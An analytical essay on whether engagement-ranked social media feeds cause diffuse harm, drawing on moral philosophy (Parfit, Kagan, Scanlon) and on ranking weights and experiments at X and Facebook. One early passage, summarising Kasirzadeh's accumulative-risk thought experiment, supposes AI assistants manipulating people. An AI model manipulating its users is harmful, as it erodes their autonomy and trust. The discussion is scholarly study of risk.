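Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk to the usual division of AI dangers into accidents and misuse. A technology creates structural risk when it changes people's circumstances and incentives in a way that makes harm more likely, even if it works as intended and nobody abuses it. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one much-debated interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid,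 all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped start and widen the war. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche.

Structural risk describes the cause of a harm, while diffuse harm describes how it is distributed, so a structural cause can lead to a single sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many structural cases, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. Whether this is true of feeds is an empirical question. If a platform ranked posts differently and its users stayed, one company's decision would change what they all see. If they left for a rival that still ranked for engagement, the problem would be structural, and an industry-wide rule would work better than pressure on one firm.

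In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a second, "accumulative" route by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening economic, political and military systems until a triggering event causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Researchers usually imagine one decisive event instead, such as a superintelligent system taking control. A thought experiment set in 2040 combines problems that might each be manageable alone: manipulation by AI assistants, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the automation of nearly 40% of jobs.

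Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a weakened society and then a trigger, but diffuse harm can occur without either. Leaded petrol did its damage in countries that remained stable and prosperous. The two ideas can overlap, since a feed that gradually eroded trust would cause a shared harm and might also contribute to the fragility that Kasirzadeh fears. But critics who say that feeds make people lonelier or more hostile don't have to predict a collapse, so evidence that society is holding together doesn't refute them.

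### Parfit's harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit uses a series of imaginary cases to attack the view that a loss too small to notice is no loss at all. On that view, a feed that harmed each of a hundred million people too slightly for them to notice would do no harm in total. Parfit begins with what he calls the Bad Old Days, in which a thousand torturers each have one victim, who is already in mild pain at the start of each day. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain, and each torturer has obviously acted wrongly.

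The torturers then change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. When all of them have pressed, every switch has turned a thousand times, and the victims suffer just as much as before. But if any one of these Harmless Torturers had stayed at home, no victim would have felt the difference.

Parfit thinks each of them acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days, and offers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then adds a tiny amount to the suffering of a thousand people, and the total is as large as the suffering he used to inflict on one. The other explanation, for readers who find unnoticeable pain absurd, is that the torturers act wrongly because together they inflict great suffering, and each knows it.

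Parfit also argues against the view that unnoticeable changes never matter. If such changes never made pain worse, a victim's pain after one turn of the switch would be no worse than after none, after two turns no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand. Severe pain would then be no worse than mild pain, which is false. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must accept either that pain can worsen imperceptibly, or that a long series of steps can make things worse although no single step does. Either way, an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody notices. Parfit's own version of the argument is about the relief of thirst, but it has the same structure.

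Parfit's last case is the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses a button that makes each victim's pain imperceptibly worse. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong but knew that many people disagreed, so at first he recommended the explanation based on what groups do together. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, records that in a later printing Parfit came to prefer the explanation based on single acts, because he couldn't see why it should matter whether a person adds to harm done by other people or by nature.

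McMahan agrees with him about that but thinks the total amount of suffering can't be the whole explanation. He thinks it also matters a great deal whether the small harms accumulate on the same people. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors", each of whom gives a barely perceptible shock to a different thousand people. A million people are then mildly annoyed for eight hours, and nobody is in agony. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer, if the torturers' shocks are also just perceptible, but McMahan finds the Inflictors' acts much less wrong. He would find it hard to judge them equally wrong even if each Inflictor had five thousand victims.

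Someone who looks at fifty posts a day in a feed sees about 18,000 a year, and one company's ranker selects them all. No single post may make a noticeable difference, but if the posts do harm together, the company resembles a torturer of the Bad Old Days, who turned one victim's switch a thousand times. Each of the thousand Harmless Torturers could argue that his own share of the harm was trivial, but the company can't, because it sets the ranking policy for every user.

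Whether each user's losses from the posts add up in this way is a factual question. If each user's total loss over several years is still tiny, the operator is more like an Inflictor with very many victims, and people who share McMahan's intuition will find the harm less serious than the sum across all users suggests.

An operator isn't excused by the fact that its users would otherwise go to a rival and be just as badly off. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. The rival's existence does limit how much good the operator could do by changing its ranker alone. A depressed teenager's many other troubles don't excuse the operator either. Like the Single Torturer, it would be adding to pain that was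 already there, and McMahan thinks adding to severe suffering is worse than causing the same amount of pain to someone who is otherwise well.

### Contributions that seem to make no difference

Users and individual engineers can more plausibly claim to be harmless than the company can. One angry comment does very little to a country's politics, and one small change to a ranker may have no measurable effect on anyone's well-being.

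Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, takes up this problem on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He imagines a factory with a smokestack so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of its poison. One molecule makes no difference to anyone's health, but when thousands of factories do the same, people fall ill. Each owner can say that the results would have been no better if his factory had released no poison.

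Kagan replies that many of these cases involve a trigger. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but one customer in every 25 causes an order for a whole crate. A customer who doesn't know their place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. More generally, if *n* people act, one unknown act triggers a total harm *B*, and the acts bring total benefits *g*, then each act has an expected harm of *B/n* and a benefit of *g/n*. If *B* is greater than *g*, the expected harm of each act is greater than its benefit, even though nearly all of the acts do no harm.

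Kagan admits that this doesn't work if there is no trigger. His example is a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. A victim with 778 switches on seems to feel exactly as he would with 777. Unlike Parfit, Kagan doubts that it makes sense to speak of an imperceptible increase in pain, and he argues that such cases can't be as they seem. The victim feels fine with no switches on and terrible with all of them, so at some point one more switch must change what he would say about his pain, and that switch is a trigger.

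The philosopher Julia Nefsky disagrees. The passage from comfort to agony may have no sharp boundary, just as no single grain turns a scattering of sand into a heap. *The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky 2016), a summary of her research, argues that an act has no chance of making a difference in some cases and a negligible chance in others. For the second claim it cites *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018), which argues against Kagan's appeal to expected results. A customer's chance of affecting the butcher's order could be far below 1 in 25 if shops and suppliers routinely absorb small changes in sales.

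Nefsky argues that an act can be useful even if it makes no difference. Many people vote in large elections because they think it helps their candidate, and she doubts that they imagine one ballot will decide the result. She thinks they are right that voting helps. She accepts that some causal contributions are superfluous, so her theory has to explain which ones help, and that is harder to do without Kagan's simple test. The duty she arrives at is also looser. People ought to avoid flying or driving enough of the time, and it is usually a mistake to ask whether one particular trip was wrong.

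By analogy, on Nefsky's view a person who occasionally joins a pointless argument online has done nothing wrong, though someone who never does anything else might have. On Kagan's view, even one comment could be wrong if it has a small chance of triggering harm. This disagreement matters for how users ought to behave, but much less for a government deciding whether to permit a ranker, because the operator decides for everyone at once. If feeds do serious harm, the operator's choice of ranking policy makes a difference that both philosophers would recognise.

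### Trivial losses and grave ones

Some philosophers object to adding up small losses even when people notice them. In a well-known 1998 example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do it at once, however many people are watching. He considers each person's objection separately, and no viewer has one nearly as strong as Jones's.

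Taken strictly, this approach does not easily explain why rescuers should save a large group from paralysis rather than one person from death. In 2014 Alex Voorhoeve defended a compromise in which smaller claims can add up, but only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Enough cases of paralysis could then outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches could.

It is hard to say where "serious enough" begins. *On the concept of a morally relevant harm* shows the problem with sorting harms into fixed categories and letting them compete only within a category. Two harms at opposite ends of one category would be comparable, while two very similar harms on either side of a boundary would not. Consequentialists avoid this problem because they let any harm, in sufficient numbers, outweigh any other. They can also point out that most people accept some road deaths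 for shorter journeys. A defender of Scanlon's approach could answer that each driver accepts a tiny risk in exchange for a personal benefit, though Cambridge Public Health observes that it isn't clear what an individual's risk measures.

For rare severe harm, Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's views are stricter than consequentialism. If a feed mildly amused a billion people and drove a few to suicide, no amount of amusement could outweigh the deaths on either view. For summed harm they seem more lenient, since a billion trivial losses could never outweigh one grave loss. But a platform that ranks for engagement is not usually rescuing anyone like Jones. If the small losses are weighed only against revenue and mild entertainment, Voorhoeve's view allows them to add up. The platform would have a stronger defence if its ranker had helped some isolated and desperate people find help they would not otherwise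 have found.

The two views also treat the earlier threshold calculation differently. A critic can say that the feed has pushed 167,000 people into serious harm, or that it has moved everyone by an amount nobody would notice. On a consequentialist view, the description shouldn't affect the total harm. For Voorhoeve, it matters whether anyone has a grave complaint, so he would need to know whether crossing the threshold is really terrible for a person.

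### Small benefits

Parfit's arguments also apply to benefits. He describes a thousand wounded, desperately thirsty men lying in a desert, and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart that will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he wouldn't notice if he already had some water. Even so, everyone should clearly pour in their pint, because together the pints relieve a great deal of suffering.

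A critic who adds up a feed's small harms must also add up its small benefits. If better ranking saved each of a billion users ten seconds of searching a day, the total would be about 2.8 million hours a day. The small benefits also include jokes, recipes and news from old friends, most of which people forget by the evening.

Multiplying a feed's effect by its number of users can't show whether the feed does good or harm, because a large population makes the total large either way. It also multiplies any error in the estimate for one person. If the feed in the threshold example lowered everyone's risk by 0.03 SD instead of raising it, about 157,000 people in 100 million would drop below the threshold. A study too small to distinguish these two effects can't show whether the feed harms or protects more than 150,000 people.

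Even an accurate total might not settle the matter, because the people who gain may not be the people who lose. A consequentialist can subtract the losses from the gains. Someone who agrees with Voorhoeve can weigh a billion mild pleasures against a billion mild annoyances, but not against a teenager's death.

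## How ranking for engagement changes what people see

A ranker affects people through the posts it shows them, so anyone claiming that ranking does harm has to first show that the ranked feed differs from what people would otherwise see. Researchers usually compare a person's algorithmic feed with the chronological feed they could have opened at the same moment. Much of this work concerns Twitter, which became X in July 2023 and has published a good deal of its ranking code.

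### How a ranker scores a post

X's "For You" feed first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers, whose posts a machine-learning system retrieves from the rest of the site, according to the description X (2026) published with its code. A model then predicts how the user will respond to each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of action, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

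To turn these predictions into a score, the ranker multiplies each action's probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is the number of points the company has assigned to that action. The score is the expected number of points from showing this post to this user. The platform sorts the posts, then uses people's responses to retrain the model.

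Suppose a like is worth 1 point, a comment 15 and a share 30. These weights are invented, but some real ones follow the same general pattern.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.70 |

Post B ranks first by a wide margin, though half as many people would like it as would like post A. Post A might be a photo of a friend's new kitchen, and post B might be a claim about immigrants.

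Post B would still rank first, by 0.13 to 0.12, if all three actions were worth one point. Post A comes first only if comments and shares count for less than likes. But a company can also give an action a negative weight. If a tap on "not interested" counted for minus 50 points, and 3% of the people who saw post B would tap it, post B's score would fall by 1.5 points to 0.20. Post A would then rank first, as long as hardly anyone tapped "not interested" on it. Nothing in the formula itself favours quarrels, so the result depends on which actions the company counts and how people behave.

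### Weights at Facebook and X

In early 2018, Facebook changed its ranking weights under the name "meaningful social interactions". *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers, small pages and groups of people who weren't friends. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) reports that Facebook applied a multiplier of between 0.3 and 0.5 to indirect links such as non-friends. Judging by the name, the company wanted people to talk to one another. But a ranker that can't distinguish congratulations from insults counts both kinds of comment the same.

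More detail is available for X. Twitter first published its code in March 2023, and according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of that code, the algorithm gave 0.5 points for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Negative feedback also had a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. A 2026 release apparently left out the weights, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research noted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. X then published its model configuration and details of its core ranking system in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

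Social Media Today reported the main weights in the August code. The newest figures come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the early December 2026 release.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | About 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | About 5 | 20 between people who follow each other |
| "Not interested" | Large and negative | −43.2 | −55.72 |

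The ranking formula gave a reply as much weight as 27 likes in 2023 and about ten likes in August 2026. By then, copying a post's link had the highest weight, at about 20 points. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight would leave the posts in the same order.

In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke angry responses. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that the company had multiplied the weight of replies to friends' posts by 15, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data for the size of the improvement. The admission that angry replies had been bringing people more ragebait is more credible, because it reflected badly on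 the company.

Mick reports that X has also begun to label posts designed to attract replies and that, according to its documentation, predicted replies to these posts add no points to their ranking score. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force. X changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and early December, so any study of its feed is best read as a description of the ranker at the time of the study.

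### Why people engage with posts they don't value

A score based on clicks and comments is a good guide to what people want only if they engage with what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps, and so refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would move it out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

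Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, system 1 takes the user straight to the next with probability *p*. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The items it wants are worth *v* on average. Every item, wanted or not, takes up time in which the user could have done something else worth *W*.

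On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. After that, system 1 keeps the user watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*). The session length is the sum of these two numbers, and the net value of the session to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Sessions get longer if either *q* or *p* rises, but the user is better off if *q* rises and worse off if *p* does. The table shows invented cases in which *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, so each wanted item leaves the user one point better off and each unwanted item one point worse off.

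| Version of the feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| More gripping | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 10 | 12 | 22 | −2 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second version from the third, because both would look like a 73% improvement. In the fourth version, system 2 can predict that a visit will leave the user worse off, so the user stops opening the app, and engagement falls from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

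In the model, the platform is trying to make its users happy but mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. Ending the pursuit of advertising revenue would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. A partial remedy under the model is to give more weight to return visits than to session length. Return visits are better evidence of what users value, because system 2 decides whether to open the app.

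The model is theoretical, so it can't be used to estimate how many real sessions resemble the third row. It also assumes that users foresee their own impulses, which limits how much they can lose before they quit. People who underestimate their impulses could go on losing for years. A sceptic might object that what people want on reflection isn't always what they really want. Someone who says they want long articles about economics and then watches football may be wrong about their own tastes.

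### Audits of Twitter and X

Milli and colleagues looked for a gap of this kind on a real platform, in an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranker would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. For each tweet, shown in random order, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

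| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
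| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The ranked feed was angrier and more hostile, but it made people happier. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel less angry, sad and anxious, reasoning that a company would select whatever brought people back, but readers felt more of every emotion measured. Readers also slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike. The exception was politics, where the ranker selected tweets that readers wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it.

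This is good evidence that ranking changed what people saw, because each person served as their own comparison. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because people who rate twenty tweets one by one for a survey don't scroll past the dull ones, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The comparison would also miss some of the ranker's influence, because the ranker affects the chronological feed too. People often follow accounts that the ranker has shown them, and they may write tweets with the ranker in mind.

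A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), measured values instead of emotions. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. Software then labelled the values expressed in posts. Users' own values broadly matched those in posts from the accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation was −0.15 between users' own values and the values that the ranker promoted from among those same posts.

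The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. The ranker's choices therefore had almost no relation to Republicans' values. The result for Democrats is firmer but still modest. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which people set the values they wanted their feeds to reflect. The order of the resulting feeds did not correlate with the order of the participants' engagement feeds.

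Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. The posts people liked or reposted tended to express values they shared. The posts they replied to showed almost no such pattern, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions. But if each reply counted for 27 likes, as in the 2023 code, and all the other actions had been likes, replies would have earned about twice as many points as everything else combined.

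That explanation is based on 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested it causally. Bier's account of what X's staff found makes it considerably more plausible.

### The pull of toxic posts

If hostile posts hold people's attention, a ranker trained on engagement will tend to promote them even if no engineer intends it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested whether such posts do hold attention by hiding them from some users. In the summer of 2022, they asked 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid from a randomly chosen group every post and comment that a classifier predicted at least two in ten readers would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

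Jiménez Durán reports in ProMarket that people who had toxic posts removed from their feeds spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and saw fewer advertisements. They spent some of that time on other sites instead, such as Reddit. An index that combined nine measures of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. These effects are small, but companies in this business celebrate a 5% rise in time spent, so they would notice a 9% fall.

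The experiment shows how people respond to toxic posts, but it did not alter the ranker. Kalra (2025) tested a change to ranking among 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform showed a random group of users posts chosen at random instead of ranked posts. Their exposure to hateful content about minorities fell by 27%, and their use of the platform fell by 35%.

Part of the first figure may follow from the second, because people who spend less time on an app see less of everything. A random feed is also a much worse product than a chronological one, so the 35% doesn't reflect the removal of hatred alone. Kalra also found that people with the random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, so evidently not all of the demand for such content came from the ranker that had been supplying it.

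### Feedback loops

These studies mostly compare feeds at a single point in time. Over months or years, the ranker, the people who post and the people who read can all change in response to one another.

In the simplest feedback loop, users' reactions become training data for the ranker. When someone replies angrily to a post, the ranker raises its estimate that they will reply to similar posts, so they see more of them. One participant in a study by Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, recalled liking a single post about a conspiracy theory and then receiving a flood of them.

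The toxic-content experiment suggests that this loop is not always so quick. People in the treated group could no longer click on toxic posts because they never saw them, so the platforms should have predicted that they were less interested. Yet the platforms kept selecting as many toxic posts for them as before throughout the six weeks. Perhaps the models relied mainly on older data or on the behaviour of similar users.

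People can also learn from engagement what to post. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, examined over 10 million posts on seven platforms. When the same person posted links to both higher- and lower-quality news sites, the lower-quality links consistently drew more engagement. That gives people an incentive to post more of those links, though it doesn't show that anyone has done so. The toxic-content experiment is more direct evidence of a related effect. The extension never hid what participants wrote themselves, but those who saw fewer toxic posts began to write less toxic ones. If their readers responded in the same way, changing the feed would have a larger effect than a short experiment on scattered individuals can measure.

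Changes in users' own preferences are the hardest to detect. If a man watches more angry political videos this year than last, the ranker may have become better at finding what he always liked, or the videos may have made him like them more. His viewing record would look much the same either way. Researchers can learn more by removing the ranker and checking whether the change persists. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, a shift in political opinions persisted after people went back to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026).

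Models show how a feedback loop could make a feed more extreme even if nobody's preferences change. Germano and colleagues imagine a platform that ranks news by popularity. Each click earns an item one point, and each like or share earns it extra points. Readers tend to click on items that agree with them and on those near the top, and readers with extreme views are more willing to like and share. If the platform gives more points for likes and shares, total engagement rises. Extreme items also move up the list, where moderate readers find and click on them, which helps keep them there. The average item people read becomes less accurate.

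D'Ignazi and colleagues tested this mechanism, first in simulations and then with people. To set the simulations' parameters, they showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles about the same event. Each article was 1.09 times as likely to attract a click as the one below it, so the top article had roughly twice the chance of the tenth. About half of the participants with extreme views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30 to 40% of the others.

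Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed as earlier participants clicked. In one version, everybody saw the same list and only clicks counted. In the other, a like or share earned an article 100 extra points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers had separate lists. In this second version, left- and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20% less often on centrist ones. On the right-wing list, the average position of extreme right-wing articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2.

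The experiment changed the reward and the personalisation together, so it can't show which mattered more. Personalisation mattered more in the simulations. Participants had to choose exactly one article from each list, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed. The results show that the loop can work with real people and needs only ordinary habits. Its strength on a platform where most posts aren't about politics is unknown. There is little field data, although Germano and colleagues found in surveys from Italy and the United States that, after Facebook's 2018 change, political extremism rose among people who relied on the internet for political news.

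### Whether behaviour or surveys are better evidence

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they tell a survey. People can easily claim an interest in serious journalism, and they like to give answers that make them look good, but spending ten minutes of an evening on something means giving up other uses of that time. In Twitter's internal experiments, the ranked feed led people to spend more time on the site than the chronological one did. A platform can also survey people about only a tiny fraction of the posts it has to rank.

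This is a reasonable defence of ranking in general. Participants in the Twitter audit rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, and millions of people in India used their app much less when its choices became random. It is a weaker defence of counting all behaviour alike, because in the audit of X, likes and reposts were fairly good evidence of people's values but replies were poor evidence.

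A second experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues is also evidence that the gap doesn't come only from people flattering themselves. The researchers showed posts of varying toxicity to 4,120 people, and those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. They also asked how much money each person would want for a later task of reading similar posts, which is closer to a real choice than an opinion about journalism. People asked for more money after seeing some of the toxic posts, which suggests that they had clicked on things they would rather not read. Other toxic posts didn't have this effect, so toxicity alone is an imperfect guide to what makes readers worse off.

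Ranking by what people say they want has a drawback, which is that it can show them less from the other political side. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated and picked out the ten the participant most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

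Kim and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They gave young American adults a minute to react to eight posts, then ten coins to divide among similar posts based on what they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave most of their coins to posts from reliable sources, but didn't favor those sources in their reactions. Twenty participants later arranged posts for a fictional young person with known political views. The feeds they made were more reliable than one ranked by engagement, and about as politically mixed.

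The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Participants in the Twitter audit chose for themselves, from tweets that were often hostile. Those in the later study chose for an invented character, from fifteen posts that the researchers had selected for balance. The researchers had also excluded people whose reactions matched their stated preferences. People may well think that others should see a variety of views but prefer not to see that variety themselves. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on values could become echo chambers, and called this "a very scary and dark reality".

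A company could also combine the two kinds of evidence, or add a goal that neither provides. When Milli and colleagues ranked the less hostile tweet higher whenever a person wanted two tweets equally, hostile content fell sharply and people saw no more of their own side than before. On Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, a ranking designed to diversify how extreme the posts were reduced exposure to contentious content compared with engagement ranking, and people still enjoyed the platform, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

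## Experiments on political opinion and hostility

Researchers have tested whether ranked feeds change people's politics by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users for days or months and then surveying them. They most often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points.

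### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let university researchers run experiments on Facebook and Instagram, and the main results came out in 2023. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content. Their polarization, other key attitudes and political knowledge did not change significantly.

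*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory that people become extreme in echo chambers, where they mostly hear from those who agree with them. The experiment followed 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. On a typical day, this group viewed 92 items from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. They also saw slightly less incivility and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, and none of 272 comparisons within subgroups was significant.

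The study could rule out changes of 0.12 SD or more in each attitude, which is good evidence against a strong version of the echo chamber theory but weaker evidence against small effects. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, so even a drastic change to the feed only modestly changed that person's exposure to politics. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that adding like-minded posts might polarize people more than removing them depolarizes people. They chose to remove posts rather than add them for ethical reasons.

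Researchers later questioned the chronological feed result because of its control group. Around the time of the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranker to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the control group spent part of the study with a ranker that was stricter than usual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and much of that difference may have come from the emergency changes. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and Meta has not published the timing of most of the changes.

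*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later contribution to the dispute, says that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

The implications for polarization are less clear. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a milder ranker than usual and could have missed an effect. But Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to untrustworthy news, not attitudes, so they did not show that the usual ranker would have polarized anyone. The dispute matters less for the echo chamber experiment, because the emergency measures presumably affected both of its groups.

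### Moving hostile posts up and down

Some researchers have since avoided relying on the platforms by using browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on X with about 1,250 people during an election campaign. The software identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. One experiment moved these posts down the feed, and another moved them up. After ten days, people who had seen fewer such posts were less polarized, and people who had seen more were more polarized. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger experiment of the same kind, gives the reduction in Piccardi and colleagues' study as 2.1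 points on the thermometer.

It seems unlikely that participants guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. At the end of the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues asked them how the extension had affected their experience. A statistical model predicted each person's group from these answers about as accurately as random guessing would.

This is the clearest evidence that reading hostile posts makes people more hostile. It is less direct evidence about ranking for engagement, because the experimenters moved hostile posts deliberately. An engagement ranker promotes such posts only to the extent that they attract clicks and replies, and it also promotes many other things.

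### Switching X's ranker on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranker that X actually used. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the ranker on for some participants and off for others.

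Among the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed ended up more conservative than those who stayed, by 0.12 SD (95% CI 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of views about policy and current news. Among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change significantly in either group.

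| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched ranker on | Stayed on ranked feed | Switched ranker off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
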